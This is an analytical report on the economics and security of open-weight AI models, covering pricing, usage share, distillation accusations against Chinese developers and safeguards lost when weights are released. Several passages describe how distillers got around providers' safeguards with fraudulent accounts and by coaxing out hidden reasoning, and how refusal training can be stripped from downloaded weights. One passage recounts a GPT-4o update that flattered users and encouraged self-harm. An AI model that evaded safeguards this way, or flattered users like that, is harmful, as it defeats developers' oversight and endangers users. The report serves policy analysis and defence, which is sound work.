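| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of running the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10 / $50 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5 / $25 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5 / $30 | $3,443 |
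| Kimi K3 | Open | $3 / $15 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2 / $6 | $640 |

List prices exaggerate Kimi K3's price advantage. Its tokens cost 30% as much as Claude Fable 5's, but running the whole index cost 43% as much, because Kimi K3 produced about twice as many tokens as the typical model. It was also the slowest of the six, at less than half Fable 5's speed. Grok 4.5, a closed model, was the cheapest to run, so open-weight developers face closed competitors even at the low end of the market.

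Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. Competition from open-weight models probably contributed, but so did better chips and more efficient models, and the estimate doesn't separate their effects.

### Who uses open models, and who gets paid

Buyers were slow to adopt cheaper open models. A study that Taboga cites found that closed models processed about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. They cost about six times as much as open models, which reached about 90% of their performance. Frank Nagle, who co-wrote the study, told MIT Sloan that most organisations didn't need to pay that much more for such a small improvement. Some may have had good reason to, since a benchmark score doesn't measure what a failure costs the buyer. Taboga thinks they were also paying for reliability and to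 avoid the trouble of switching.

A year later the picture on OpenRouter was very different. Taboga estimated how much of its traffic went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from the four companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

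Most of the rest went to open-weight models. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, put their share at 69.1% in mid-2026, and Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models in August had open weights. The four companies lost share, but the market was growing so fast that their own traffic still grew 39-fold in 18 months.

OpenRouter's customers can change models easily, so they are more likely than most to switch to a cheaper one. The figures leave out ChatGPT subscriptions and companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

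Usage at hosting companies is another sign of demand for open models. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The comparison somewhat overstates Fireworks' relative volume, because the dates are months apart and the OpenAI figure covers only its API.

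Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue. In July Mozilla estimated that open models accounted for about a third of AI usage but 4% of revenue. On those figures, closed models earned about 12 times as much for the same amount of use.

### Closed developers' revenue

Closed developers' sales have grown quickly despite the competition. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third, according to *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was close to $50 billion. Its revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

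Anthropic's growth did slow, from about 147% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, when Z.ai and Moonshot AI had both just released strong models. Some customers were also unhappy about their bills. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, calling the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Taboga mentions the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. But growth of 147% in a quarter could hardly have continued anyway, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter.

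Closed developers' revenue is rising, but they might have charged and earned more without open-weight models. Patience argues that open models can set the price without winning much of the market. The size of the effect on prices is unknown because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have charged without Kimi K3.

The threat would be most serious for a developer that has promised to spend money it hasn't yet earned. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter, so an 11% price cut would eliminate that profit if costs and sales volume stayed the same. OpenAI had less room to cut prices in 2025, when its costs were $34 billion, more than twice its revenue.

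### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

Fear that cheap open models would damage the AI industry first affected the stock market after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 through its API, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and reported very low training costs. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on 27 January, according to *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026).

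Nvidia sells chips, so its shares fell for a different reason from the one a closed developer would worry about. If companies could train and run excellent models so cheaply, investors reasoned, they would need fewer chips. Taboga compares this episode with the days around the release of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI priced much closer to the leading closed models:

| | DeepSeek-R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
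|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

Investors seem to have thought Kimi K3 was worst for other Chinese companies selling similar models. In the same few days, crypto-exchange futures linked to Anthropic's value fell by 1.8% and those linked to OpenAI's by 5.0%, though few people trade them. Alibaba's shares fell by only 0.7%; it also publishes leading open-weight models, but has a large business apart from them. Taboga warns against treating any of these movements as the effect of a model release. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July investors were also reacting to an escalation of the war between the United States and Iran.

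The fear about chips proved wrong, at least over the following year and a half. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, and then to $96 billion, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Taboga sees this as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of something rises when it becomes cheaper or more efficient. Reasoning models and agents use far more tokens per task than earlier chatbots, so demand for chips might have grown even without DeepSeek.

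But R1 was a weak test of the threat to closed developers. Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic's revenue depends on.

A finished AI service needs more than a very good set of weights. Taboga lists what else customers pay for: software that manages the model's work, connections to search and company databases, reliable computing capacity, and a supplier they can hold responsible when something goes wrong. Within days of announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them.

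### Why companies give models away

Training a model and then letting competitors sell it looks like a bad business decision. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimated from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness to developers covered less than half of its immediate costs. Developers who release open models must expect to gain later or from something else they sell.

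Cheap AI models can help Nvidia sell more chips, because more companies can afford to use the models and running them requires hardware. The newsletter A Letter a Day describes Nvidia's $26 billion investment in open-weight research as a way to stop closed developers from keeping money that customers might otherwise spend on chips. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* makes a similar point and warns that Nvidia's models could put pressure on Anthropic's prices. But Nvidia can't undercut closed developers too much, because they are also major customers for its chips.

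Cloud companies have the same incentive. Amazon earns money when customers run Ergo on its computers, and Microsoft rents out computers that can run anyone's open model. In July 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft led a group of companies that called on American policymakers to support open weights. In a letter, the group said that open models encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on (Microsoft, 2026). Wider use of such models could also increase Nvidia's chip sales (Shepard, 2026).

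Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known business case for open weights in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) calls it one of the clearest explanations of why Meta released its models. Zuckerberg said that Meta's business wasn't selling access to models, so giving Llama away didn't undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI the way its apps depend on Apple's phones. If outside developers adopted Llama, their tools and improvements would make it cheaper and better for Meta too. Giving Llama away also weakened a product that OpenAI and Google were trying to sell, at little cost to Meta, which earned its money from advertising.

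Governments have their own reasons to want open models. Chinese developers benefit from state-guided investment funds, public spending on computing, and vouchers that help companies pay for it. Taboga cautions that this support doesn't prove subsidies explain any particular model's low price, since good engineering and commercial strategy can also lower prices. American companies also present openness as part of a contest between countries. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive described its open-weight release as a response to the prospect of the world building on Chinese models.

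*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* also considers what a country like Britain, which buys most of its AI from abroad, could gain from open models. They could reduce foreign developers' profits there without a new tax. But the government would then have less profit to tax, so a country that wants public revenue might prefer a levy.

Reputation matters most to little-known companies. A start-up with no sales team abroad can publish a strong model and have thousands of developers trying it within a week. Z.ai says in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) that it needs the wide distribution of an open release to get feedback from real tasks. Some of those users may later pay for Z.ai's own service, since running a 744-billion-parameter model themselves is so difficult.

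### Can open developers pay for the next model?

Z.ai is listed in Hong Kong, so its accounts show how well this strategy works. In the first half of 2026 its revenue grew fivefold:

| Z.ai, first half of the year | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 million yuan | 954 million yuan ($142 million) |
| Share of revenue from its cloud service | 15.2% | 86.5% |
| Gross profit | 95 million yuan | 252 million yuan |
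| Research and development | 1,595 million yuan | 2,131 million yuan ($317 million) |
| Loss | 2,358 million yuan | 2,072 million yuan |

In 2026, Z.ai's gross profit (revenue minus the direct costs of providing the service) covered only about 12% of its research spending. At the same gross margin, Z.ai would have needed about 8.5 times as much revenue to cover all of it. Another year or two of fivefold growth would be enough if research costs stopped rising, but they rose by a third in the past year.

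Z.ai also roughly doubled its average API price in 2026, even though anyone can host its models. A year earlier, it sold API access at roughly what it cost to provide, with a gross margin of about zero. After the increases, the margin was 24.6%. Other hosts can stop Z.ai from charging far above the cost of computing, but they can't force it to keep selling at cost, because they have to pay for computing too.

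DeepSeek also raised its prices for output tokens on 16 August 2026, to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Mozilla calls this the first increase in an open model's list price. Some of the price advantage that open models had in 2025 may therefore have come from developers charging unsustainably low prices.

For now, investors are paying for much of the research. DeepSeek had revenue of $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to Fortune, and was trying to raise $7.4 billion at a valuation of $74 billion, about 600 times its annualised revenue. MiniMax lost $1.87 billion in 2025, according to Mo, Pan and Chen. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $116.6 million, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*.

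Anthropic took in more per day in the third quarter (about $183 million) than Z.ai earned in six months. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposes a share sale that would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion, roughly eight times what DeepSeek was seeking.

Large companies with other income can afford to give models away for longer, but they can change their minds. Meta built its reputation in AI on Llama, yet in October 2026 it withheld the weights of its most capable model, Muse Wonder. Three days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. Patience remarks that Meta now has one model to sell and another to give away, and makes no money directly from either. Zuckerberg had defended releasing Llama by arguing that Meta didn't sell access to models. Meta now wants to sell access, which gives it a reason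 to keep its best models closed.

If other developers did the same, the models they had already released would still limit what closed developers could charge for tasks those models do well, but closed developers would face less competition on new and harder tasks.

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes scenarios in which both open and closed developers survive. The cost of training a leading model rises from $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030. Closed developers recover this from the minority of customers who need the best model, while open models handle routine work. By then, adapting an existing open model to a "good enough" level would cost only about $5 million, but this depends on somebody continuing to train and release new base models, which costs much more.

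### Where the profits would go

Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT who previously worked for Meta, thinks open weights will redistribute profits without stopping AI investment. He made this argument in August 2026 in *Some Simple Economics of Open versus Closed AI*, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published. He restates it for a general audience in *No, Anthropic won't be the only company left*.

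He begins by arguing that AI models are hard to protect. Competitors can learn from a published method or from a model's behaviour, and may train on its outputs. When inventors can't prevent copying, he says, the profits go to whoever owns the scarce things people need to use the invention. For AI, these include chips, data centres, customer relationships and private data. A manufacturer with decades of records about its own machines could combine them with an open model and match the best closed model on the tasks it needs done.

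Catalini expects routine tokens to become a cheap commodity, like electricity, and specialised ones to keep earning a good profit. Closed developers can do well as long as they stay ahead, and they are already moving into fields such as law, finance and health, where they can sell more than a model. That brings them into competition with their own customers, some of whom will turn to open models to avoid depending on a rival.

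He compares AI developers with the American railways. By the estimates he cites, the railways returned 3.5% to their investors in 1890 but 48% to society as a whole. Farmers, manufacturers and shops such as Sears gained most of the benefit. More than 100 railway companies went bankrupt after the Panic of 1893, but people kept using the tracks.

The comparison supports his claim about who profits, but it is less reassuring about investment. The railways' investors paid for the tracks before they knew how poor the returns would be. If AI investors expect most of the value to go to others, they may refuse to fund the next model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* gives some support to this worry. In its model, when the gap between closed and open models narrows by about half, customers gain the equivalent of 18% to 49% of their annual spending on closed models, but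 the developer's share of the total benefit from an improvement falls from 74% to 51%. Catalini replies that chipmakers, governments and companies that use AI have their own reasons to pay for open models. Nvidia's spending fits that view, though Z.ai's losses suggest that it doesn't yet work for everyone.

### Why some people welcome the threat

People who fear that a few companies will control AI see lower profits for closed developers as an advantage of open weights. If businesses, schools and governments all depend on two or three suppliers, those suppliers can raise prices, refuse customers or decide what everyone's AI will and won't say. In *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (2026), Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini discuss what would happen if a handful of developers came to dominate. Ben Horowitz co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups that would benefit from cheaper models.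 Many people without such a financial interest share the concern. Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, whose signatories include Susan Athey and David Autor, urges governments to promote open-source AI instead of restricting it.

Catalini adds that many different models would be safer than a few, because they would be less likely to all fail in the same way. He also thinks strict regulation could protect the largest closed developers from competition, which the technology doesn't do.

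Some doubt that open weights do much to spread power. *Open for Business* (2023) accepts that the most open systems let outsiders inspect and build on them, but argues that openness alone doesn't create real competition, because a few companies still control the computing power and data needed to build and run large models. Catalini says Dario Amodei has made a related point, naming chips and computing infrastructure as the places where power would collect if open models won. Both men have a position to defend, but they agree that the money would go there.

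They disagree about how long such power would last. Catalini argues that high prices for chips and data centres encourage other companies to build more, although this takes years, while Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* expects the supply of advanced chips to remain concentrated. Nvidia is also expanding beyond chips. It publishes its own open models, and in August 2026 Fortune cited reports that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models, for $12.9 billion.

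## How much do open-weight models owe to distillation?

Closed developers complain that they pay for research and rivals then copy the results through distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused most of China's leading open-weight developers of doing this on a huge scale. Distillation probably helped those developers, especially in post-training, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

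### How distillation works

A developer that has the weights of both models can run them on the same text and compare the probabilities they give to every possible next token. The usual measure of the difference is:

difference = Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student)

The sum covers every token the models know. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and training adjusts the student's weights to make it smaller. In this invented example, the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens are possible:

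| Next token | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Sydney | 8% | 40% | 15% |
| Melbourne | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Difference from teacher | 0 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

When a student model is trained on a teacher model's probabilities for the capital of Australia, it learns that the right answer is Canberra and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne. That extra detail lets the student learn a lot from each example.

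Someone who uses a closed model through an API usually sees only the text, so they get "Canberra" without the 90%. To distil it, they collect many answers and train the student to make each token in them more probable. With enough samples, this pushes the student towards the same probabilities as the formula does, but it takes many more samples because each one carries less information.

A rival can also use the teacher for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against criteria, which produces the rewards this training needs. A rival can have the teacher write tens of thousands of practice tasks as well. The student then learns from its own attempts, with the teacher supplying the tasks or the grades.

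Distillation works best for skills that are visible in the teacher's answers, such as how to set out a proof or when to run a search. It passes on rare facts poorly, because the student is trained only on those that the prompts happen to bring up. Long tasks are also difficult, because the teacher's examples continue from the teacher's own steps and give the student little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Safeguards often don't transfer either. A distiller has no use for refusals and can delete them, and filters that run outside the teacher never appear in its answers.

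Distillation saves money because learning from a good answer is much easier than finding one. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a developer using reinforcement learning alone must pay for about 1,000 attempts to get one success to learn from. If a teacher model solves the same problem half the time, the developer can get a correct answer with about two requests. The developer also avoids paying for the failed experiments that went into building the teacher.

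### Permitted and forbidden uses

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic acknowledges. They can also distil other companies' models when the licence permits it. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models based on Qwen and Llama, and R1's MIT licence lets anyone train models on its answers.

The dispute is about distilling closed models, whose terms of service typically forbid customers from using the outputs to train a competing model. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says Chinese developers get access through resellers who run networks of fraudulent accounts, and that one network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

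Distillation doesn't depend on open release. A closed developer can distil a rival's model and sell the result through an API, and outsiders would find this harder to detect because they couldn't examine the weights. Closed developers can also distil open-weight models, with the advantage of seeing the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token.

### The accusations

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. According to The News, OpenAI said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from. It also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs automatically.

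Eleven days later, Anthropic publicly attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. It said it traced the exchanges through IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot AI staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This fits a plan to copy the best model available, though ordinary customers might also have switched.

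In June Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April, according to Tom's Hardware. Its September report gave much higher numbers, which appear in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The periods differ, so the last column gives a daily average:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
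|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These figures measure traffic, some of which may never have become training data. Anthropic says resellers mix distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Chinese companies also use Claude for everyday programming, which breaks Anthropic's rules but isn't distillation. Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic holds the logs. Anthropic also has an interest in the issue because it competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on chip exports to China.

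On 23 April, the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, also accused groups, most of them Chinese, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" when he wrote to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a more detailed document, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They said Moonshot AI had used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3.

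Parts of the agencies' account are unreliable. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, months before either existed. The agencies may have meant later DeepSeek models. Their list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose Apache licence permits distillation. These problems are a reason to be cautious about the details, but they don't disprove the main accusation.

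OpenAI made another accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an attempt, starting in early July, to extract its models' "protected reasoning", the internal record of how a model works through a task. Closed developers often hide this record because a student model can learn from the steps as well as the answer. OpenAI said the operators got the reasoning out by manipulating their interactions with the models, without breaking its encryption or entering its databases. It linked part of the campaign to Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence.

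### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless and without legal basis. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, and that the United States wants to suppress competition (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the accusations to American unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

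The companies have said less. DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times when the newspaper published its article on Anthropic's letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the allegation about thousands of fake accounts. The charge of a double standard is stronger when it concerns training data in general. American developers trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, and Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement alongside the company's complaint.

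### How much of the catching up can distillation explain?

In a July statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei said that distillation can't make Chinese models equal to American ones but can bring them "to within a few months of the US frontier". He argued that it needs much less computing power than training from scratch, so it partly makes up for China's shortage of advanced chips. The American agencies go further and call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns, which reflect the companies' effort but don't measure how much their models improved.

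Distilled text can make up only a small part of the data for a large base model. The agencies say the six companies extracted "billions of tokens". Even 100 billion would be 0.35% of the 28.5 trillion tokens in GLM-5's main training run. A developer still has to gather the rest of the data and pay for the chips.

Post-training uses far less data than the main training run, so good examples from a stronger model could make a large difference there. The dates are consistent with this. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, whose gains came entirely from post-training, in mid-August, and Anthropic's figures for the company cover 17 days in June and July. Claude Fable 5 came out about five weeks before Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, so any data from Fable 5 almost certainly arrived too late for K3's main training run. But the dates can't show how much of the improvement came from Claude and how much from the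 developers' own tasks and graders.

Some evidence suggests that these developers also add abilities of their own. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) compared Z.ai's GLM-5.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, its alleged teacher, on ten private security tests. The models had to find and exploit real vulnerabilities that were not public, including one that allowed an account takeover at a large American bank. GLM-5.1 did better overall. Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, also beat Opus, and a Qwen model small enough for a laptop beat it on some of the tests.

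A student that only imitated its teacher would be unlikely to beat it on problems neither had seen. Reinforcement learning is a likely explanation, because a student can start with the teacher's methods and then improve through practice. The student might also have learned from several teachers. The results are good evidence that distilled models aren't always inferior, but they don't show that Z.ai could have done as well without Claude. They also cover only one field, and the newer closed models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better than GLM-5.1.

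A closed model's answers don't reveal its architecture, so the Chinese developer DeepSeek could not have obtained its sparse attention method by collecting them. Open-weight models were also close to the frontier before the alleged distillation campaigns began in late 2024: Llama 3.1's lag at its release in July 2024 was almost as short as Kimi K3.1 Pro's. But Meta had far more chips than the Chinese developers, so its success doesn't show that they could have kept up without distillation.

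ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a possible comparison because its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This suggests that at least one well-informed person in the industry thought distillation was quite valuable.

New defences against distillation may soon provide a better test of how much it matters. In October Anthropic said early results showed that its safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%. If distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, models trained after the safeguards took effect should fall further behind, unless their developers find another model to distil or a way round the defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale in October and had a short lag, but Moonshot AI could have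 collected data for it over the summer.

Most likely, distillation shortens the lag, mainly by making post-training cheaper and faster, while the base models and many of the methods are the developers' own work. Amodei's claim is plausible in that form. Training two copies of the same base model, one with the teacher's data and one without, could settle the question, but only the developers have the means to run that experiment.

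### Who pays for the research?

Distillation can hurt a closed developer even if the copy is never as good as the original, because it shortens the time in which the developer can charge extra for a new ability. Suppose a company spends $600 million developing an ability and earns $100 million a month from it until a rival catches up. If that takes 12 months, the company earns $1.2 billion, twice what it spent. If distillation lets the rival catch up in four months, the company earns $400 million, $200 million less than it spent.

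In *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, Osmonbekov (2026) presents this as a question for Anthropic's investors, who need to know how well the company can defend its lead. Distillation adds to the price competition from open-weight models, since a rival that skipped some of the research has less spending to recover from its customers.

Distillers, however, depend on the companies whose models they copy. They can't learn from a model until they have access to it, and they would have less to distil if closed developers could no longer afford to improve their models. Closed developers might respond to distillation by releasing their best models later, which would also make paying customers wait.

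Defences against distillation can also inconvenience honest customers. Anthropic's safeguards forced some developers to update their software, and the company said they could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so a customer wrongly suspected might receive worse answers without knowing why.

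### Is distillation illegal?

Training on another model's outputs is not illegal in itself. The clearest claim against an unauthorised distiller is breach of contract, because anyone who opens an account agrees to the provider's terms. That claim is hard to pursue against a company in China that used resellers and false names. The provider also has no such claim against someone who downloads the finished model, because that person never agreed to the terms.

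Other laws fit distillation less well. US copyright protects work by human authors, so it usually doesn't cover a model's answers. Trade secret law may protect hidden reasoning more than it protects answers a company sends to its customers. Creating fake accounts could break fraud laws, however the distiller used the answers. Osmonbekov reported in June that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation.

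Congress has considered a more specific law, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. A House committee advanced it on 22 April 2026, a week after its introduction. The bill would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The White House memo of 23 April committed the government to sharing intelligence with American developers and exploring ways to hold foreign distillers accountable, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

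The government can also act without a new law. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that it could respond with sanctions and "Entity List designations" when covert distillation amounts to theft. The Entity List restricts trade with the foreign organisations on it. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), adding Chinese AI developers to the list would effectively cut off access to them for Americans who don't have a licence. China's Ministry of Commerce has promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

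## What security controls are lost when weights are released?

When someone asks a closed model to help with a crime, the developer has several chances to stop them. One program can block the request before it reaches the model, another can check the answer, and staff can close the account. These controls run on the developer's computers, so people who download the weights don't get them.

| Control | Closed model | After the weights are public |
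|---|---|---|
| Screening requests and answers | Users can't switch off the developer's filters | Whoever runs the model decides whether to use a filter |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for misuse across all its customers | Hosting companies can watch their own customers, but nobody sees private use |
| Rate limits | The developer caps the number of requests | On a private machine, only the hardware sets a limit |
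| Identity checks | The developer can verify customers before giving them access | Hosts and download sites can do this, but people can share copies |
| Banning accounts | The developer can cut a customer off | A host can too, but the customer can go elsewhere |
| Patching | The developer can update the model for everyone | Users choose whether to install a new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | The developer can delete only its own copies |
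| Training to refuse | Part of the model | Still part of the model |

Refusal training is the only one of these controls stored in the weights, and people who hold the weights can remove it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that only one skilled group has to do so. That group can publish the altered model for people with no special skills to download. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which has a stake in how people judge open releases.

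Patching and withdrawal also matter when nobody intends harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

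Monitoring can be useful even if it misses most misuse. Suppose a closed developer has a 5% chance of detecting each of a criminal's requests, independently of the others, and bans the account at the first detection. The criminal's chance of making 100 requests without being banned is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the criminal runs released weights on a private computer, the chance is 100%, because the developer can't see the requests or block them. Criminals can open new accounts with a closed developer, but this takes effort and gives the developer more evidence.

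Researchers have tried to recover some of this visibility by tracing models. A developer can watermark a model by adding an identifying pattern to its weights. Researchers can also compare two models' weights to see whether one descends from the other. But Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes such as quantization can make current watermarks undetectable, and that tracing the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Even a perfect method would identify only the model, not the person using it.

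Few developers have reported using safeguards designed for open weights. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six sets of documentation mentioned removing harmful material from training data, and one, for gpt-oss, included tests of deliberate tampering. None mentioned training models to resist tampering or releasing them in stages. Some developers may have used these methods without reporting them, and the review predates GLM-5.3.

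### Filtering the training data

Developers can delete dangerous material from the training data, because a model can't reveal what it never learned, even if someone removes its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with information relevant to biological weapons. The researchers used a list of keywords to flag documents and a small model to judge the flagged ones. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering.

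The filtered models did just as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material using up to 10,000 training steps (adjustments of the weights) and 300 million tokens. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

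But the filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave them a document containing the answer. Someone who connects such a model to a search tool may therefore recover some of the knowledge the filter removed. Casper and colleagues think a model that lacks this knowledge might search less effectively, as human novices do, but they know of no test of this in large models.

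Filtering also becomes harder with more data. If 0.01% of GLM-5's 28.5 trillion training tokens were dangerous, a filter that caught 99% of them would still miss 28.5 million. Nobody knows how much a large model could learn from them. Filtering has also had mixed results. It has worked best when researchers removed material on a whole area of science, and one version applied to gpt-oss was ineffective.

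Filtering a model's original training data doesn't prevent it from learning skills later through practice. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. A developer also can't delete everything a hacker needs to know without making the model worse at fixing software.

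### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. One method is to repeatedly simulate such retraining and adjust the weights to make it less effective. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) used this method and reported safeguards that withstood hundreds of steps of hostile training.

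Later defences have not clearly improved on that. Casper and colleagues say that developers of new methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that the best methods withstand only several hundred training steps when other researchers test them. The difference is smaller than it looks, because one step can use many examples. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, and a defence that works against one kind of tampering may fail against another.

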